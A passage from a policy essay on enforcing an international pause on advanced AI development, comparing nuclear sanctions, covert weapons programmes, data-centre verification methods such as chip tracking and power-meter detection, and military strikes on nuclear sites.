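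A spy, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, brought the programme to an end. He was the institute's deputy director, and in January 1988 he disappeared from Taiwan with his family. American officials then visited the site and found a shielded laboratory that violated Taiwan's earlier promises. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut down the research reactor. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that Taiwan still denied any plan to make weapons.

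Hufbauer counts Taiwan in the 1970s as a case where the threat of sanctions alone succeeded. Pape counts it as a failure because Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Both descriptions are fair, since Taiwan never got a bomb but needed watching for 12 years. The United States could watch it closely only because Taiwan could not risk refusing.

During the Cold War, 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons of their own. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy 2015) explains this with a study of West Germany between 1954 and 1969. A threatened ally can never be certain that its protector will stay, so reassurance alone may not stop it from seeking a bomb. The protector also has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one, and promise to stay if it doesn't. This works only on an ally that could not easily defend itself.

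West Germany wanted nuclear weapons even with hundreds of thousands of American soldiers on its territory. It gave up that aim under a mixture of threats and promises, and signed the NPT in 1969. The promises mattered as much as the threats. Miller points out in *Article Review 50* (2016) that West German interest in the bomb revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear force under shared control.

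### States that had already tested

The sanctions on North Korea are a poor model for a pause because they came too late, though MIRI cites these "crippling sanctions" as a good example of how the world can treat a country that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, but the UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions on the country until October 2006, days after its first nuclear test.

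The United States had little trade with North Korea or aid to it left to cut, and China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, did not want its neighbour to collapse. China voted for much harsher sanctions in 2016 and 2017, but by the end of 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and flown a missile that could probably reach the American mainland. In 2024 Russia, by then a buyer of North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

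When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required President Bill Clinton to cut off aid, arms sales and government credit to them, and to oppose international loans. Japan also suspended new loans, but Russia and France did not join in. American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, so Congress exempted farm exports within two months. It later let the president waive most of the other sanctions.

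George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001 because the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Both countries had announced that they would stop testing, and neither has tested since, but they kept their weapons. The United States had also cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but it resumed the aid because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

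### Libya and Iran

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The UN had imposed sanctions on it in 1992, but those were a response to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. They led Muammar Gaddafi to hand over two suspects in 1999. The UN then suspended its sanctions, and it lifted them in September 2003. Libya still wanted the United States to lift the broader American sanctions.

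Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq was starting. In October the Americans and their partners intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Supporters of the Iraq war credit Libya's decision to disarm to fear of an invasion, while others credit it to the sanctions and the offer of normal relations, and the timing is consistent with both. It also helped that Libya had little to surrender, since most of its centrifuges were still in their boxes.

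In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that Libya's disarmament deal was a trick to leave the country defenceless. Other governments could draw the same conclusion, because the deal did not save Gaddafi, whether or not a nuclear weapon would have.

Iran was under UN sanctions from December 2006 but kept adding centrifuges. Pressure increased sharply in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. According to a response to Hufbauer's essay, the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between doing business in American financial markets and doing business in Iran. Iran's oil exports roughly halved.

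In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. Iran agreed to an interim deal that November and a full one in July 2015, under which it gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. Hufbauer had rated the Iranian sanctions a "marginal failure" a year earlier. China and Russia negotiated alongside the United States, which had made its demand easier to meet by accepting that Iran could keep some enrichment.

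Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. From 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to weapons grade. European governments brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

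### What separated success from failure

| Target | Result | Time from pressure to result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Dropped the French plant, then backed down on the weapons programme | About 6 and 17 months |
| Taiwan | Made repeated promises, then shut its reactor | 12 years |
| West Germany | Signed the NPT | Up to 15 years |
| North Korea | Kept its weapons | No result in 20 years |
| India and Pakistan | Stopped testing but kept their weapons | No disarmament by 2001, when sanctions ended |
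| Libya | Gave up its programmes | Nearly 12 years from the first UN sanctions |
| Iran | Accepted limits that lasted until the deal collapsed | 7 years from the first UN sanctions, 16 months from the oil embargo |

Dependence on the country applying the pressure explains much of this pattern. South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany relied on the United States for their survival, whereas North Korea relied on China. Economic damage explains less. Pape found no significant relationship between how much a target's economy lost and whether it gave in, and Iraq held out in the 1990s after losing almost half of its national income.

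A target is also more likely to give in if no other great power will help it, which is why the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe mattered so much. Iran signed when the major powers negotiated together, but ignored them when they were divided.

Timing mattered at least as much. The states that gave up their programmes had not yet built a weapon, and sanctions have never persuaded a country that had tested one to disarm. Getting a holdout to reverse course would be even harder after it had trained a dangerous AI model, because it could hide copies of the model on ordinary storage drives.

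The target must also believe that the pressure will stop if it complies. CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has made this harder to believe. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions, and the United States later invaded it. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 deal that the United States was slow to honour, though North Korea also cheated by running a secret enrichment programme. The overthrow of Libya's government, years after it gave up its nuclear programme, and the collapse of the Iran deal further weakened the credibility of US promises.

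A coalition could make its promises more believable by having several members give them. It should also be careful about what it asks for, because a government that thinks the coalition really wants to remove it has little reason to stop its AI programme.

### Pressure on an AI refuser

An American ally with a large stock of chips would be in much the same position as South Korea in 1975. If the United States were in the coalition, it could threaten to withdraw military protection as well as chips and software. On Gerzhoy's account, it would also need to promise the ally protection against other countries' AI, perhaps including access to the coalition's best permitted models. The Taiwan case suggests that the coalition should put inspectors in the data centres immediately, because an ally that made a promise just to gain a few months could finish a training run in that time.

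A small, rich state that hosts data centres could withstand a trade embargo for a while by spending its savings. But these states often keep much of their wealth abroad, where the coalition could freeze it, and they may also depend on foreign protection. If a foreign company runs the data centre, its home government could order it to shut the machines down, which would be much quicker than persuading the host. The coalition's main worry would be that the United States or China, if either stayed out, would offer the state chips and protection.

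China would be much harder to pressure because it can retaliate. On 4 April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Triolo, a critic of American technology controls, presents this as a response to those controls in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. But it also came two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. By July, Washington had promised to allow H20 chip sales to China again.

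In the next, even faster round, China widened its rare-earth controls on 9 October, less than two weeks after the United States extended its blacklist. A truce suspended both measures three weeks later. Triolo expects China's leverage to constrain American action for a decade. He also thinks China will probably never license magnets for American military use, and all American missile guidance systems contain them.

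China's retaliation worked within weeks or months, faster than most of the sanctions in the table. But China was asking Washington to relax particular trade measures, a far smaller concession than stopping a national AI programme. If the United States refused to join and China belonged to the coalition, the same leverage would be one of the few strong forms of pressure available, because the other members could not threaten American companies with exclusion from the dollar system.

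### Whether sanctions can bite in time

The successful sanctions episodes in Hufbauer's data lasted 4.4 years on average. Pape found an average of 14 months from sanctions to success, but from only eight cases, including the three unclear ones. If an open refuser needs 12 months to catch up and the coalition takes two months to agree on a response, sanctions have ten months to work. Of the results in the table, only South Korea's decision to drop the French plant came that quickly. If the refuser needs only six months to catch up, sanctions have four, and no result in the table was that fast.

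Sanctions would have more time to work against a third state that was two years behind in AI. Even then, Hufbauer advises imposing the full sanctions at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt and rally its public. Governments usually increase sanctions gradually while they try to persuade more countries to join them.

Deterrence uses none of the response window because it works before a programme starts. Members could write the penalties for refusing into their laws when the pause began, as the US Congress did for nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They would also have to limit who could waive those penalties. American presidents used waivers to continue aid to Pakistan through the 1980s while it kept building its bomb.

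## Finding hidden programmes

The threat of sanctions deters a government from cheating only if it expects others to find out. Governments have hidden several large weapons programmes since the 1970s, and how others discovered them gives some idea of how much warning a coalition could expect.

### How long earlier programmes stayed secret

Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were visiting. It belonged to the NPT, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre. Around 1982 Iraq began secretly trying to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which use large magnets to separate out the form of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s, so few analysts were looking for it. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not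 visit. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but UN inspectors later identified more than 20.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only because of the Gulf War. The UN Security Council made Iraq accept intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and an Iraqi defector described the calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme the following month.

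The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme more easily, because the 1972 convention banning such weapons provided for no inspectors. In 1973 Moscow founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that developed them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

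Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, though American intelligence probably knew of it already. Western intelligence services then found a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow and watched it for some time before the American, British and French leaders made it public in September 2009.

| Programme | Start | Public exposure | What exposed it | Scale |
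|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A lost war, a defector and inspectors | Thousands of staff |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 to 1992 | Defectors | More than 30,000 staff, according to one defector |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group | Planned for about 50,000 centrifuges |
| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | Intelligence services | Planned for about 3,000 centrifuges |
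| North Korean centrifuge hall | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to an American scientist | About 2,000 centrifuges |

North Korea's centrifuge hall was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. Satellite images showed the building but not the centrifuges inside it.

In most of these cases, people were more useful than sensors. None of the programmes was discovered within 12 months, which is the entire catch-up time in Gan's main example. Iraq and Iran still had no bomb when their programmes were exposed, because enriching uranium takes years. A coalition watching for a hidden AI project may not have that much time.

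The table probably makes detection look worse than it is, because it leaves out programmes that the United States noticed early, such as South Korea's. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, points out that inquiries and news investigations expose intelligence failures rather than routine successes. But the table also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, which has the opposite effect.

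### How well intelligence services judged what they found

After discovering a programme, a coalition also has to judge how advanced it is. According to Good Authority, since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated countries' progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. *Misunderestimation* (2006), the forerunner of a 2014 study by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, describes a more mixed record, in which American intelligence overestimated some nuclear programmes and underestimated others.

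American analysts also tended to overestimate how many countries would get the bomb, partly because they paid more attention to what a country could build than to what it wanted. These findings are compatible, because an agency can suspect too many countries and still underestimate the few that are trying to build a bomb. Forecasts seem to have improved, and the online appendix to Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests several explanations for why.

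If the coalition behind a pause underestimates a hidden project, it will think it has more time than it does, but if it suspects too many states, it will tie up its inspectors and use up political goodwill investigating innocent ones.

### What inspectors gained after Iraq

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check those declarations with measurements and surveillance. Iraq passed these checks while building a separate programme that it never declared.

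The IAEA already had the right to request special inspections elsewhere but had hardly used it. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea after laboratory samples contradicted the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced it would leave the NPT, a decision it suspended in June.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state that accepts it has to describe much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts, and report its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also take samples at other locations to look for traces of undeclared work.

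More than 140 states have brought the IAEA's Additional Protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by making access to undeclared sites a condition of membership from the start. Inspectors would still have no access to states that never joined, so the coalition would have to rely on intelligence there.

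### The false alarm of 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned the following month. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later. Their own search team eventually concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

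The failure of 1991 contributed to the one in 2003, because analysts who had missed a large programme tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign of good hiding. Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A member of an AI agreement could have the same trouble accounting for a few thousand chips that it had scrapped or resold years earlier.

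In 2003, weapons inspectors in Iraq were reaching the right conclusion, but the governments that wanted a war invaded before they had finished. A coalition could reduce the risk of a similar mistake by agreeing in advance on a fixed period for inspectors to investigate a suspicion, and by forbidding the use of force during it. If a hidden programme could catch up quickly, that period would have to be short.

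### What a hidden AI programme would give off

A large AI project needs chips, electricity, cooling, a building and skilled staff, and each leaves some trace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to look for violations and gives an example of how a state might try to defeat each, so a coalition would need to combine several.

The best place to start is the chip supply, because so few factories make advanced chips that inspectors could count most new ones as they left the production line. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

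Counting new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders learned of many shipments, though often long afterwards.

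Large data centres are also visible from above. Epoch AI finds them through news reports and satellite images, then checks building permits and company documents to estimate how much computing power they hold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found discrepancies at both. Inspectors therefore shouldn't rely on announcements alone, even for sites nobody is hiding.

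Private researchers can also help, as in 2021, when they used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 new missile silos in the Chinese desert. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* notes that private organisations, rather than Washington or Beijing, could decide when to publish the discovery. This makes it harder for a government to suppress an awkward finding, but also harder for the coalition to investigate one quietly.

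### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for hidden data centres from the checking of known ones. In a known data centre, inspectors need to confirm that the operator has described its work truthfully, that the models have the required properties, and that no large job is missing from the records. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely.

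| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices on the network | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | The best versions need new hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether a site did more work than it declared | Inspectors probably need a separate trusted cluster to check samples of the work |
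| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three layers could start soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that most of the methods they review need years of development, though inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately.

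*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from the premise that governments may not sign an agreement unless they can tell whether others are keeping it. Many of its verification options also appear in Baker and colleagues' report, including a registry of chip locations and challenge inspections, which one government can demand of another at short notice. Harack and colleagues add inspections of chip factories.

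Power meters are among the more advanced technical options. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the repeating rhythm of a training run in a data centre's electricity use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tried worked. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs when it used a full day of readings. In small experiments, the disguise also roughly doubled or tripled the compute needed to reach the same result, or worse.

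That result is encouraging because inspectors can use the meter without trusting the operator or reading its code. But nobody has yet reported the same performance in a real data centre with a hostile owner, and a meter can only be installed in a building that inspectors already know about.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If that is roughly right, money isn't the main obstacle to checking declared sites.

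### How large a site could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most specific public estimate of what a search could find. It concludes that a data centre with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents is mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is deliberately hiding it. A site that size uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Data centres below that size look increasingly like ordinary commercial premises and are much harder to detect.

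The difficulty of finding a hidden programme also depends on how many data centres could host one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than ten megawatts, although this is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length, but there could be as many as 30,000 data centres that use more than 100 kilowatts.

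The 10,000 figure is based on a single open analysis, in which a program classified buildings from images. The program recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that if a state actively concealed its work, nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

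Production records give a rough upper limit on the size of a single hidden cluster. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is also traceable, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. There is no sign that anyone has gathered that many in one place.

Whether 10,000 is small enough depends on the limit the coalition wants to enforce. At the rate used earlier for the California threshold, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, but only about three days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Searching for buildings could therefore help enforce a treaty that restricted only the largest training runs, but a treaty as strict as MIRI's would have to rely on tracking the chips themselves. This problem would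 get worse each year as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips.

### Plan A's hidden Chinese project

The AI Futures Project has done the most detailed modelling of a covert AI programme. According to Astral Codex Ten, it expects the United States and China to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is large because the model assumes the world will have far more chips by then.

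A secret project can win only if it stays hidden and advances quickly enough. The scenario puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent, as quoted in a reader's comment published by the AI Futures Project, and concludes that the project would not be worth attempting.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret project would need more than ten years to do what the open frontier would have done in about one, because it has so few chips. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million, half of them used for AI research. Gan's rule that the speed of progress scales with the square root of research compute offers a rough check. With a two-hundredth of the world's research compute, the secret project would move at about 7 per cent of the open frontier's speed and need 14 years to make one year's progress. With 1.5 million chips, it would need eight years.

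These figures compare the hidden project with all the world's developers working as one, but developers duplicate a lot of each other's work. If the right comparison is a single company with a fifth of the research chips, the 14 years fall to about six and the eight to less than four. A decade therefore looks optimistic. Even four years is much longer than the 12 months in Gan's example, because Plan A starts by locating nearly all the chips.

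The commenter who quoted the 10 per cent estimate objects that China could gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that cheating would not be worthwhile. A government with little to lose might keep a hidden project as insurance, in case the deal collapsed or the other side was cheating too. Its decision would depend on what would happen if the project were discovered, as well as on its chance of finishing first.

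Researchers may also discover a much more efficient way to build superintelligence. In a discussion of Plan A hosted by the AI Futures Project, one participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could then each run such systems in secret, and the deal might hold only if both were too afraid of the technology to try. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms for this reason. If the discovery happened anyway, tracking 98.5 per cent of the chips would no longer be enough.

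### How weak signals add up

A coalition may never get a photograph of a secret data centre, but several unreliable sources can still make a programme hard to hide. Suppose that customs records, electricity use, satellite images and whistleblowers each have a 5 per cent chance every month of producing a lead good enough to send inspectors. One of these sources alone would expose the programme within a year 46 per cent of the time. If all four are independent, the chance that they all miss it for a year is

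0.95^(4 × 12) ≈ 0.085

The coalition would therefore find it about 91 per cent of the time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains why this favours the inspectors: a state trying to stay covert has to succeed every time, so the inspectors can keep adding checks until the state's risk outweighs its gain.

But a year may be too long. In the earlier illustration, the refuser needed 12 months to catch up and governments needed five to decide and act, which would leave seven months to find the programme. With the four sources, governments would have a 76 per cent chance of finding it by then.

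The sources are unlikely to be independent, because a government that is good at hiding purchases is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet. Suppose half of covert programmes are careless, with a 9 per cent chance of exposure from each source every month, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 5 per cent, but the coalition now finds only 69 per cent of programmes within a year, because it catches nearly all the careless ones but only 38 per cent of the careful ones. Within seven months, it catches a quarter of the careful ones. Countries with experienced security services, including the United States and China, would presumably be among the careful.

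Innocent states produce suspicious signals too. If each source had a 1 per cent chance each month of wrongly pointing to a law-abiding member, that member would have a 38 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, the same as the careful cheat's chance of setting off an alarm. The coalition could then not use an alarm to distinguish between the two until inspectors had visited the site.

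Correlated reports also make false alarms look more convincing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme. It then receives three reports, each three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 75 per cent if the reports are independent, but only to 25 per cent if all three repeat one informant, because they then count as a single report.

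Before the Iraq war, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. American analysts had not been able to question him properly, and a few other sources seemed to support his story. An AI coalition should therefore require its members to disclose the sources of their evidence, at least to a small joint panel, before it treats several national reports as confirming one another.

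### When inspection reveals too much

Stronger inspections would settle many of these doubts, but governments often have good reasons to refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that inspections expose weaknesses the other could exploit in a war. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer to limit their weapons.

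Saddam Hussein's government was hiding things from the UN inspectors, but it also had grounds to fear that some of what they learned could help its enemies. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

The same problem helped to prevent a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Moscow was worried about spying and offered three at most. War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments settled for a treaty that didn't cover underground tests.

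AI inspections could expose several kinds of secret. A list of declared data centres would show a rival where to bomb or sabotage. Access to training code could reveal algorithms, which in Gan's model would speed up the follower and shorten the catch-up time that the inspections are meant to protect. Some of the chips may also be used for military or intelligence work.

To address part of this problem, Baker and colleagues propose monitoring devices that would analyse sensitive data on site and report only whether it matched the operator's declaration. Both sides would first have to be confident that the devices could not secretly copy the data. The rules would apply only to projects using thousands of chips.

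Plan A instead accepts the exposure and makes nearly all AI research public. A researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agrees on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this would make violations much easier to spot. But it would also expose valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead, so the researcher expects governments to settle for outside auditors with more limited access. When METR recently investigated risks at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance what to ask, and the companies could redact their answers, which left little room to discover problems nobody had thought of.

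The conflict between inspection and military secrecy is sharpest in the search for hidden sites. Inspectors can monitor a commercial data centre without learning much about a country's defences, but a government that wanted to hide a data centre would probably put it on a military base or in an intelligence facility. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and lets the host cover sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. No member has ever demanded one, partly because that would be a public accusation.

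An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year, as the test-ban negotiators tried to do, and expect both sides to use them all. Visits would then be routine rather than accusatory, and inspectors could check a doubtful report without first persuading their governments that it was true.

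## Sabotage and military force

If a coalition finds a prohibited programme and can't persuade its government to stop, it can try to disable the programme by force. The MIRI draft allows this as a last resort. Governments have bombed or sabotaged nuclear programmes often enough to give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of an attack.

### Two reactors that Israel destroyed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

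Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, has argued that Iraq never fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes and disputes this view. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a stronger claim, that the raid permanently ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions. That can't be right, because inspectors uncovered a large enrichment programme in 1991.

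Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and that the raid triggered one. The raid also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower method. The new programme was very inefficient, but within a decade Iraq was almost able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The political scientist Dan Reiter adds that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried.

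Nobody knows whether Iraq would have sought a bomb without the raid. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid slowed Iraq at first but made it more determined later. A coalition that needed only another year or two might accept that, but one that hoped to maintain a halt for decades might face a larger and better hidden programme.

Israel's second raid, on 6 September 2007, had a better result. It destroyed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria, built with North Korean help. Syria denied the building was a reactor, bulldozed the site and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Syria is not known to have started another reactor, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made that difficult anyway. Its programme was also easier to stop than Iraq's because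 it depended heavily on one building and one foreign supplier.

Israel could not have counted on Syria not to retaliate. *The Begin Doctrine*, a study of the two raids by the Israeli think tank INSS, lists sanctions, missile fire and full-scale war among the risks of such an attack. It also warns that a less drastic solution may appear if the attacker waits.

### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

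The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought it was much shorter, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Even so, the operation did very little harm compared with an air raid, since it killed nobody and did not start a war.

### Syria's chemical weapons

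A threat of force can also work without an attack. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and President Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then helped broker a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and their ingredients, and foreign ships had taken the last of this stockpile away by June 2014.

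But Syria had not declared everything. The convention's inspectors kept finding gaps in its account, and in April 2017 a government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, inspectors said there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in Syria, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

The threat removed far more chemical weapons than an air raid could safely have destroyed. But it worked because Russia, the target's patron, wanted to avoid American strikes, and because the target could give up most of its stock while keeping some back. A state or other actor that refused to join the pause could respond to the same pressure by handing over its largest data centres and keeping copies of its models.

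### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. A preliminary American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting continued on and off for months.

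The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Israeli nuclear specialist Ephraim Asculai told Cohen (2026, *The threat from Isfahan*) that they had significantly delayed the programme, but that Iran still had what it needed to rebuild.

Inspectors, however, know much less about Iran's programme than they did before the bombing. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. The agency can no longer say how much there is or where it is. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it. If enriched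 further, that uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

Iran has also kept inspectors out of facilities that were not bombed. The June 2025 attacks did not hit 13 of its 22 declared facilities, but in the latest quarter as of November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station.

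Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

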